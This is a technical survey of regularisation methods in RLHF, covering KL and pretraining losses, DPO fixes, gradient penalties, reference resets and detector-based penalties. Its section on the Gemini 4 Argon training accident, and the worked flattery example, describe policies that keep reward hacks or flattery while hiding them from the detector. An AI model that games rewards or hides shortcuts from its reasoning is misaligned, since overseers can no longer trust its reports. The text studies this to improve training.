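| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
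| QuAC, questions in a conversation (F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining loss recovered most or all of what PPO had lost, and human raters liked the answers about as much as before. But without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, far below GPT-3's 27.5.

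Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the KL coefficient β in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without the pretraining loss. Even at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuAD did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference policy made little difference. By contrast, any pretraining loss coefficient γ of at least 20 restored both scores in the same model, with a small drop in reward. The KL penalty probably falls short because it compares the policy with the reference only on the policy's answers to the training prompts, which does little to constrain how the policy handles other kinds of text.

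The term also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run above a certain learning rate diverged. The KL penalty was still needed, as raters gave the best scores at a β of 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ones at 0 and 2. The term also did not prevent forgetting indefinitely. When the 1.3B model trained for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

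Adding the pretraining loss usually lowered the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The share fell in seven of nine combinations of three prompts and three model sizes. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, it fell from 52% to 29% for the 1.3B model, from 57% to 46% for the 6B model and from 75% to 69% for the largest. Web text contains many of these misconceptions, so a loss that rewards predicting it may partly undo the effect of RLHF.

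### Curated text instead of pretraining text

Moonshot AI added the same kind of loss to reinforcement learning for Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, but used hand-selected, high-quality examples instead of random pretraining text (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). The developers wanted to stop the model from forgetting these examples and from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. The report credits the loss with substantially better generalisation, but its description includes neither a coefficient nor a comparison run.

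Curated examples should avoid the problem with misconceptions. But if they include answers to prompts like those used in reinforcement learning, the loss directly affects the same answers that the reward is meant to change, and a developer can no longer treat the loss as protecting unrelated abilities.

The more reinforcement learning makes a policy forget, the more the policy needs such protection. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), summarised by Lambert in *Regularization*, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same improvement on a new task. In their experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the policy's own answers, which favours solutions close to the original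 model.

InstructGPT's finding that a stronger KL penalty failed to restore the lost abilities does not necessarily contradict this result. The measure used here averages over the original model's answers, so it grows when the policy stops producing them, whereas the usual penalty averages over the policy's answers and is small in that case. Also, even if a quantity predicts forgetting across many runs, controlling it may do little to prevent forgetting.

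### A likelihood loss on preferred answers

DPO has a different problem. Its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose β = 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and of the rejected answer by 25. The gap grows by 20, and the loss for a pair that started at the reference policy drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has compared.

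A common remedy, which Lambert traces to work by Pang and colleagues in 2024, adds the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer:

DPO loss − α log π(y_w|x)/|y_w|

Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the preferred answer, including any chain of thought, and α is the coefficient. Meta used a loss of this kind with α = 0.2 for Llama 3 to preserve the format of answers and keep the preferred ones from becoming less likely.

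The likelihood loss matters most for pairs that the policy has already learned. DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer with a weight of β times the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong ranking of the pair. At β = 0.1, this weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens. With α = 0.2 and an answer of 100 tokens, the likelihood loss has a constant weight of 0.002. This is negligible at first and exceeds DPO's weight only once the model is about 98% confident in the correct ranking.

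Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the likelihood loss also guards against errors in the reward. Their argument imagines an adversary who chooses the reward r after seeing the policy. The adversary wants the policy to look bad compared with a baseline distribution of answers, b, but pays a price for contradicting the annotators. The policy should do as well as possible in the worst case:

max over π, min over r of E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + η L(r)

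L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward r on the comparisons, and η sets the price of contradicting them. If the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter, we can solve for the policy first. For any fixed r, the best policy is the KL-penalised optimum, π_r, and the first and third terms together come to β log Z(x). Writing r in terms of π_r, as in DPO, then cancels Z(x) and leaves

η × (DPO loss of π_r) − β E_b[log π_r(y|x)] + constant

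Dividing by η gives the DPO loss plus a likelihood loss with coefficient β/η. If the baseline b is the distribution of preferred answers, the result is the remedy above without the division by length. A developer who trusts the comparisons less should choose a smaller η, which makes the coefficient larger.

A guarantee based on this argument requires several assumptions. Annotators must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward must be one the adversary can pick. The set of possible rewards must be convex, or close enough to it, for the swap to be valid. The comparisons must also cover the answers of whichever good policy the trained policy is meant to match, but not every possible answer.

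The first assumption is the most limiting, because it restricts the argument to errors that arise from having too few comparisons to determine the reward. If annotators consistently favour padded answers, the reward that best fits their choices also scores padded answers higher, and the likelihood loss then trains the policy to imitate the padded answers they preferred.

### Entropy and chi-squared terms

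An entropy bonus can also be read as a KL penalty with an unusual reference. If there are N possible answers,

H(π) = log N − KL(π‖uniform)

so the bonus pulls the policy towards giving every answer the same probability, whereas the ordinary penalty pulls it towards sensible text. This is why the bonus preserves variety but, as its optimum shows, also makes nonsense more likely.

Developers can encourage variety without changing the objective. Kimi K2's developers sampled answers at a high temperature early in training so that the policy would try more approaches to creative writing and hard reasoning. They lowered the temperature later because too much randomness made the outputs less reliable. The temperature affects which answers the policy learns from, but does not keep pushing the policy towards randomness.

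The chi-squared divergence keeps the reference policy but, like the Rényi divergence of order 2, reacts more strongly than KL to large changes in probability. It is defined as

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1, with y drawn from π

Maximising E[r] − βχ² gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) max(r(x,y) − s, 0)/(2β)

where s makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum has the same form as under a limit on that Rényi divergence.

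The chi-squared penalty differs most from KL on rare errors. In the earlier example of a judge that overrated rare bad answers, the KL-penalised optimum raised their share from 0.1% to 96%. The chi-squared optimum at the same β raises it to only 0.6%. A rare answer that really is excellent also becomes only about six times as likely.

The chi-squared penalty does not correct the ranking of answers. In the three-answer example with no length penalty, lowering β to 0.1 gives the padded answer 99% of the probability under KL and 71% under chi-squared, so it ranks first under both. The two penalties also differ in strength at the same β, so a fair test has to tune β separately for each.

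The Rényi experiments by Zhang and colleagues are relevant to this choice because the Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), so limiting one also limits the other. However, the advantage they found over KL was for artificially heavy-tailed rewards and a single untuned coefficient.

### Why a flat optimum might mean an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise the gradient. Their argument is about how flat the proxy reward is around the policy that training reaches. An optimum is flat if small changes in the policy's weights barely lower the average reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot.

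The gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes with the weights. Where the gradient stays small, a small change in the weights cannot change the reward much, so penalising large gradients steers training towards flat optima. The gradient is zero at every optimum, flat or sharp, so the penalty works by discouraging the steep slopes around sharp peaks. It therefore affects which optimum training reaches more than which optima exist.

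Small changes in the weights cause small changes in the policy's outputs, so at a flat optimum, outputs close to the policy's usual ones should have similar proxy rewards.

The last step connects this to accuracy. Suppose true quality changes gradually, by at most L for each unit of distance between two outputs. Two outputs within a distance δ can then differ in quality by at most Lδ. If the proxy reward separates them by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

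2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

where P is the probability that two outputs of the policy form such a pair. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. A flatter optimum has fewer of these pairs, which lowers this bound on the error.

The proof treats outputs as points in a continuous space, with normally distributed noise around an average output. Text has no such average and no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for example with a model's internal representations. Even then, the assumption that the true reward changes gradually is doubtful for mathematics, where one wrong digit can make a correct solution worthless.

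A proxy reward can also be wrong where it is flat. A reward model that adds 0.004 points per token has a gentle slope everywhere, so this argument gives no reason to expect the penalty to stop a policy from exploiting it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could even favour flat but incorrect optima, though they did not observe this.

Their measurements support the argument better than the proof alone. As they trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, the size of the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current answers tended to fall together. In another experiment, a strong gradient penalty moved the policy to answers on which the reward model was more accurate than it had been at the start, which neither a KL penalty nor reference resets did.

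### Computing the penalty

Let φ stand for the policy's weights and L(φ) for the training loss. The penalised loss is

L(φ) + (γ/2)‖∇L(φ)‖²

The exact gradient of the second term involves second derivatives for billions of weights. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from the difference between two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights.
2. Move the weights temporarily to φ + εg₁ and compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same answers.
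3. Restore the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

If the loss surface is flat, the two gradients are nearly equal and the correction is small. All the experiments used ε = 0.001. In the mathematics experiments, γ was also 0.001, so if we ignore gradient clipping, g₁ cancels and the method updates the policy with the gradient from the shifted weights. The method is then very similar to sharpness-aware minimisation, an older technique for training networks that generalise well.

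In principle, the shifted policy should generate its own answers for the second gradient, but reusing the old ones saves time and also gave the best result in a small test. The penalty adds little time overall because generating answers takes most of each step. In one experiment, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with the penalty and 0.06 seconds without it.

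### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues found that reference resets, a simpler technique, also lead to flatter optima. A reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy, usually every 200 steps in their experiments, and training continues with a KL penalty towards the new reference. They compared resets with a fixed reference on Reddit summaries, using a separate gold reward model to measure how often each policy's summary scored higher than the human-written one.

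| Policy | Before training | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The formula for the optimum does not explain these gains. If training converges fully before each reset, every stage multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). After k stages the result is

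π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(k r(x,y)/β)

which is the optimum for the original reference with β divided by k. Resets should then be equivalent to a weaker KL penalty. But for Pythia 1B no fixed β matched them, and neither did a schedule that lowered β in the same steps, although the schedule did better than a fixed value.

The path of training must therefore matter. After each reset, the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the optimum became flatter. Longer intervals between resets generally helped, as this explanation predicts. Ackermann and colleagues add that each new reference holds the policy near the good region it has just reached, which a weaker penalty towards the old reference would not do. Their experiments do not separate this effect from that of the flatter optimum.

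Kimi K2's training resembles a reset at every round. It minimises the average of

(r(x,y) − r̄(x) − τ log[π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)])²

where π_old is the policy that generated the current batch, r̄ is the average reward for the prompt and τ is a coefficient. At τ = 1, if one answer scores 0.5 more than another, a full step multiplies its odds by 1.65. Ten such rounds multiply them by 148, because each round measures the change from a new starting point. Ackermann and colleagues count this as a KL penalty, while Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, counts Kimi among the models without one. The term restrains each update but does not keep the policy near any fixed reference. If flatness develops only after the reward has levelled off, such frequent resets would also be too short to produce it.

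### The gradient penalty against the KL penalty

The next table compares the explicit gradient penalty, used without a KL term, with the alternatives. AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and GSM8K figures are the share of problems solved. All policies are Qwen 2.5 models.

| Task and policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
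| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, and its gains were largest where a language model judged the answers. A 0.5B policy trained with the penalty and a 1.5B judge reached about the same accuracy as one trained with a 4B judge and no penalty, and it took slightly less time to train.

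On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5B policy with three starting models and reward models. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets did best with the most accurate reward model and worst with the least accurate one.

The results with the rule-based reward need careful interpretation because the rule also rewarded format. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, and following the required layout earned up to 3. Without a penalty, the policy mainly optimised for layout, which is easier to learn. With the gradient penalty, formatting was slightly worse but more answers were correct. A developer could also have tried reducing the weight of the format reward.

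A similar pattern appeared on MATH, a set of competition problems. A 1.5B policy solved 46.3% of them before training, 54.8% after training without a penalty and 57.6% after training with the gradient penalty. On the hardest group of problems, accuracy without the penalty rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With the penalty, it reached 16.2%. No run on MATH used a KL penalty, so these figures show only that the gradient penalty is better than no penalty.

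The KL penalty may also have been at a disadvantage on GSM8K. Neither β nor γ was tuned for that task, but the learning rate was chosen from two values for the gradient penalty and fixed at one for the KL penalty. The KL estimate was also included in the loss, a method that did worse than subtracting it from the reward in experiments by Shah and colleagues.

The case for an explicit penalty is most doubtful on summarisation, where the main comparison tested resets and the penalty appears only in small tests of design choices, with one run per setting. With Pythia 1B, the penalty's best win rate was 58.4%, below both the tuned KL penalty (62.2%) and resets (78.1%) in the main comparison. The runs may have differed in length or other settings, but there is no evidence here that an explicit penalty can replace resets on this task. The win rate was also sensitive to γ, falling to 48.7% when γ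 was about three times smaller and to 47.6% when it was about ten times larger.

### Which terms last

Lambert calls the many regularisers that disappear after one model generation "scaffolding", because they served only to stabilise a particular training set-up. For example, Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2's reward model, so that clearly better answers had to score higher by a wider gap, and dropped it for Llama 3. The pretraining loss is a partial exception, since a version of it returned in Kimi K2 three years after InstructGPT. It addresses forgetting, which better rewards do not prevent.

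Even the KL penalty towards a fixed reference is becoming less common in models trained to use tools. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that Kimi K3 uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a training recipe for terminal agents, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final version.

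The main source of instability in such training is drift between the policy that generates the text and the policy being trained. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and by then the policy being trained can differ from the one that generated the early turns. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability grew beyond about 10 turns and did not occur below 5. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. This limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated its latest data, but not how far it eventually moves from the original model.

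## Penalties on specific bad behaviour

Some faults are easy to name, such as flattery, repetition, harmful instructions, or shortcuts that satisfy a test without solving the task. To discourage one of them, a developer can write a rule, train a classifier or fit a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. If s(x,y) is the detector's score for the unwanted behaviour, the policy trains on

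r(x,y) − λs(x,y)

A program can count tokens exactly, but a flattery detector misses some flattery and flags some honest praise.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Let B mean that an answer shows the bad behaviour and D that the detector flags it. The share of flagged answers is

P(D) = P(B) P(D|B) + P(not B) P(D|not B)

Training can reduce the share of answers that the detector flags by making the behaviour rarer, which is the aim. The share also falls if training lowers P(D|B), the share of bad answers that the detector catches, or removes answers that trigger the detector without showing the behaviour.

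Suppose the policy comments on users' poems, and the reward model gives honest comments 1 point and flattering ones 2. The detector catches three-quarters of the reference policy's flattery and wrongly flags one in six honest comments. With β = 0.5 and a penalty of λ for each flagged comment, the optimal policies are:

| Policy | Honest, not flagged | Honest, flagged | Flattery, flagged | Flattery, missed | All flagged | All flattery |
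|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Optimum, λ = 0 | 14% | 3% | 62% | 21% | 65% | 83% |
| Optimum, λ = 1 | 32% | 1% | 19% | 48% | 20% | 67% |
| Optimum, λ = 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 59% | 0.5% | 60% |

At λ = 3 the detector flags almost nothing, yet flattery is more common than before training. The detector now catches less than 1% of it, so its accuracy on the reference policy's comments does not predict its accuracy after training. A larger λ would hardly help, because the penalty cannot change the relative odds of two comments with the same detector score, and missed flattery and unflagged honest comments both score zero. Honest comments that trigger the detector, perhaps because they praise a good poem, have disappeared.

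The penalty still does some good, since flattery would reach 83% without it.

### A probe for sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. RLHF can increase it, perhaps because annotators often prefer answers that match their own views. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic answers from others in four labelled datasets. They subtracted λ times the probe's score from the reward.

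To choose λ, they generated 32 comments on each poem in a set and measured how much the rewards and the probe's scores varied. They set λ so that the penalty's average standard deviation was 0.75 times the reward's. For example, if the rewards had a standard deviation of 2 and the probe's scores had one of 3, λ would be 0.5. This rule gives the original reward more influence than the penalty, whatever the scale of the probe's scores.

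For the test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems under three conditions: the user gave no opinion, liked the poem or disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Papadatos and Freedman measured how often the comment was more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user gave no opinion, minus how often it was more positive when the user disliked the poem than when the user gave no opinion. This gap should be near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and is 100 points for a completely sycophantic one. Choosing the best of up to 32 comments by the original reward widened the gap, while choosing by the penalised reward narrowed it.

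This is a mild test, because best-of-32 sampling moves a policy by at most about 2.5 units of KL. Papadatos and Freedman did not train a policy with the penalty, which would have optimised harder against the probe, and they acknowledge that probes can be brittle. They also left measuring how much the penalty reduces performance to future work. The gap does not measure whether the comments are accurate, since a model that condemned every poem equally would score zero.

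### Repetition and mixed languages

A detector can measure some faults directly, such as repeated text. A repetition penalty can use the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared in the answer. If 40 of an answer's 100 sequences are repeats, the score is 0.4, and at λ = 0.5 the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.2. This catches all exact repetition of four words or more, but it misses paraphrases and penalises legitimate repetition in refrains, tables and proofs that work through similar cases.

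Language mixing is another visible fault. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an earlier version that mixed languages in its chain of thought. To discourage this, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

number of words in the target language / number of words in the chain of thought

The share of words in the target language is one minus the share of other words, so the reward is equivalent to a penalty on other words with λ = 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point. Reasoning entirely in the target language leads to the correct answer 55% of the time, and reasoning with 20% of its words in another language does so 60% of the time. Their expected rewards are 1.55 and 1.40, so training favours consistent reasoning despite its lower accuracy. In DeepSeek's comparison, the loss of performance was slight, and the developers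 accepted it because people find consistent text more readable.

Accuracy and language consistency conflict more sharply in smaller models. *Think Natively* (2025) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on multilingual reasoning. GRPO with an accuracy-only reward gave the best accuracy but a language consistency of zero, because the policies learned to answer in English. With a soft consistency reward, the models still had trouble keeping to the right language, especially the smaller one. *LANG* (2026) reports that a prompting method raised the consistency of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 23.3% to 85.1% on a multilingual mathematics test, with an 11.3% drop in accuracy.

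The conflict is at least partly avoidable. *LANG* adds hints in several languages to training with an explicit consistency reward. On the same test, a combined measure of accuracy and consistency, averaged over four models, was 24.1% higher than with GRPO and a consistency reward alone.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing languages helps a model reason. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing persisted in DeepSeek-R1 despite the consistency reward. Restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved performance on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on German translations of mathematics problems, and its average accuracy across ten languages rose from 31.8% to 71.5%. They suggest that such training carries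 over to other languages partly because the model is free to reason in a language other than the question's.

*Logic-RL* (2025), however, found that language mixing significantly lowered reasoning ability. Task difficulty may explain part of this result, since *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models are worse at keeping to the requested language on harder tasks. If models mix languages mainly on hard problems, mixed-language answers will be wrong more often even if the mixing does no harm.

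A developer could let a model reason in any language and require only the final answer to be in the user's language, but instructing the model to do this is not enough. At the highest difficulty, two reasoning models that were allowed to reason in any language fell below 90% answer-language consistency, one in six of the eight languages tested and the other in seven.

Language mixing is easy to see, but penalising it still requires a precise detector. *Think Natively* reports that its method for training a model called M-Thinker improved both language consistency and accuracy. The method uses a standard language-identification tool to make one yes-or-no decision about each response, and adds a reward from a judging model for the quality of the reasoning. But *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) used a stronger judge and found that M-Thinker's reasoning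 often contained Chinese and English words even when it had been counted as consistent. A yes-or-no decision gives partly mixed text full credit if the tool classifies it as consistent, whereas a reward based on the share of words in the target language, like DeepSeek's, still gives the more consistent of two responses a higher score.

### Harmful and rare outputs

DeepSeek trained a safety classifier on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. On safety prompts, the classifier's score replaces the helpfulness score, so DeepSeek did not need a λ to weigh the two scores on the same prompt. DeepSeek also used general instruction data and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking.

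Ordinary penalties work poorly on rare outputs, however accurate the detector. DeepSeek's first stage of reinforcement learning sampled 512 answers per step. At that sample size, a policy that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times would produce one about every 20 steps, and the penalty would have no direct effect in between. Over a billion queries, the same policy would give about 100,000 harmful answers.

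RePULSe addresses this problem with its second model, which searches for low-scoring answers. For the smaller policy, the reward model's scores ranged from about −7 to 7, and Zhao and colleagues counted answers scoring below −5 as bad. They chose this strict threshold after reading examples. It misses some bad answers, but a looser one would have included many that were merely irrelevant or nonsensical.

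Along each method's frontier, average return (the reward minus the KL penalty) fell as bad answers became rarer. At low rates of bad answers, RePULSe lost less return than even training with a reshaped reward that penalised low scores more heavily. This supports the idea that RePULSe's advantage comes from finding more bad answers to learn from.

Searching for bad answers roughly doubles the computation per update. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave RePULSe half as many policy updates as the other methods, and it still did better. But they had chosen strong KL penalties so that training would come close to converging. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did much worse than alternatives that had twice as many updates. The second model is also a capable generator of harmful answers, so it could do damage if someone stole or leaked it.

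### The Gemini 4 Argon training accident

A penalty can also reduce the signs of a behaviour without reducing the behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model.

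| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to reward hacking | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The share of shortcuts that the reasoning mentioned, P(D|B), fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the associated features did, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect fewer such words per answer, not fewer openly discussed shortcuts.

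The frequency of such terms stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but it does not establish that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because shortcuts can also become more common as a policy learns which ones earn reward.

The incentives explain the change in wording. Suppose a shortcut raises the reward by g and mentioning it is penalised by λ. The policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, which loses g, or by not mentioning it, which loses nothing. Even when λ is much larger than g, the policy therefore gets the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

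The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work. Light pressure on the chain of thought could improve performance, but heavy penalties on undesirable reasoning made the chain of thought a less reliable record of what the model was doing.

### Penalising the fault or a sign of it

These cases suggest asking whether the detector measures the fault itself or only a sign of it. Repeated sentences and unwanted changes of language annoy readers, so removing them removes the problem, even if accuracy falls a little. When a model writes about taking a shortcut, the harm is in the solution and not in the sentence, so a penalty should depend on whether the solution does what the task required.

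Whether a piece of text should be penalised can depend on its purpose. Foreign words in a chain of thought are a fault if users read it, but may be useful reasoning steps if they do not. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but applied its safety classifier to both the reasoning and the summary because harmful content can appear in either.

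Sycophancy is harder to penalise because it can't be defined by a word count, and a probe can only detect signs of it. There is still a good argument for penalising it, because selecting answers by the original reward made the model more sycophantic in Papadatos and Freedman's experiments. The policy can already exploit a reward model that overrates flattery, although Yang and colleagues warn that every added term gives the policy something new to exploit.

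How much the penalty helps depends mainly on what the detector misses. If the detector in the poem example caught 97.5% of the reference policy's flattery instead of 75%, the penalty at λ = 3 would reduce flattery to 14% instead of 60%. To find out whether the detector has missed bad behaviour, a developer needs people, or a second detector not used in training, to judge the trained policy's answers, including those the first detector did not flag.

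## Choosing and adapting the coefficients

Every auxiliary term adds at least one coefficient, and each added coefficient multiplies the number of training runs needed for a full search. With five candidate values for each of three coefficients, such as β and the weights on a length penalty and a sycophancy penalty, a full search takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs. A fourth coefficient would raise the total to 625. Developers therefore copy values that worked elsewhere or use a rule that adjusts the coefficients during training.

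### Why the search is hard

Rewards have an arbitrary scale. Suppose one reward model gives every answer double another model's score. Both rank the answers identically, but a developer who switches to the model with the larger scores must double β and λ to keep the same optimal policy. The spread of scores also changes during training. If it halves, a penalty with a fixed λ has twice as much influence relative to the reward.

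The settings also interact. The *ODIN* experiments on length bias included a large search over β, PPO's clipping range, a cap on rewards and other settings. A narrower clipping range raised the quality-length frontier by about 2.5 points without the cap, but its effect was more complicated with the cap, which also made β matter less. *ODIN* concludes that no simple tuning rule guarantees a much better frontier.

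The proxy reward cannot show which setting is best. By definition, the policy trained with λ = 0 maximises the KL-penalised proxy reward, so choosing λ by that score would always remove the auxiliary penalty. The score would also fail to reveal over-optimisation because, as Lambert notes, over-optimised runs look healthy. Each setting therefore needs a separate test of quality, preferably at several points in training.

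Such tests are noisy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, calculates how many runs with different random seeds a fair comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two settings, at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

n = 15.7 σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. In Verma's experiments σ was about 5 percentage points, so detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per setting and detecting 2 points takes almost 100. Few developers can afford this. With one run for each of 125 equally good settings and the same σ, the best result would be about 13 points above the average by luck alone.

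### Fixed values

Developers most often choose a fixed β between 0.001 and 0.1, but a penalty that works in one set-up may be unnecessary in another. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained LLaMA 7B with PPO on AlpacaFarm, updating only small LoRA matrices. Averaged over three runs, the policy beat the reference answers 46.7% of the time with a KL penalty of β = 0.02, 48.2% without a KL penalty, and 49.8% with a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the trained and initial policies with their average.

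Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA already restrains the policy because most of the weights stay frozen. They did not have the resources to test this by training the full model. In the AlpacaFarm experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, which used different models, removing the KL penalty lowered the win rate.

Some methods calculate a coefficient instead of copying it, though each rule still contains a number that the developer has to choose. Papadatos and Freedman set their sycophancy penalty so that its spread was a fixed fraction of the reward's, which removes the dependence on scale. Hahami and colleagues derive the uncertainty coefficient from β, and QGLAS adapts the length bonus to the quality gaps in each group.

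### Adaptive KL control

Early RLHF did not use a fixed β. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, Ziegler and colleagues, who first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β after each update:

1. Compute the relative error, e = (KL − target)/target.
2. Clip e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.
3. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1e.

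If the target KL is 10 and the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2. β then grows by 2%. At this maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double, so a brief jump in KL has little effect on it. Runs with different seeds also end at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare.

Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the KL penalty. TRL, a widely used training library, still included an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4, but its developers deleted it when they rewrote the code. Another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

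The advantage of a KL target over a fixed β is that it does not depend on the scale of the reward. If the scores double, the rule gradually doubles β. But the best target still depends on the reward model, since the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured came at a higher KL for larger reward models. A target also may not transfer between algorithms, since reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation in their experiments.

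### From penalties to constraints

The same idea works for other terms. Instead of choosing λ for a length penalty, a developer can require the average length to stay at or below a target L. The standard way to do this is to solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ(E|y| − L)

If the average length exceeds L, a large enough λ makes the objective as low as one likes, so the best policy must respect the limit. The coefficient λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts along with the policy. After each ordinary policy update, the program computes the current average length ℓ̄ and sets

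λ ← max(0, λ + η(ℓ̄ − L))

where η is a step size. With η = 0.00001, an average of 300 tokens and a target of 200, λ rises from 0.002 to 0.003. If the average falls below 200, λ shrinks, and it can reach zero.

A constraint only automates the search for λ, because the optimal policy for any given λ is the same as with an ordinary penalty. Automating the search makes the result less sensitive to the reward's scale. In the earlier example with three answers, λ = 0.004 brought the average length to 116 tokens. If another reward model doubled all three scores, the same λ would let the average rise to 185 tokens, and the policy would give the padded answer 45% of the time. With a constraint of 116 tokens, λ would instead settle at about 0.008.

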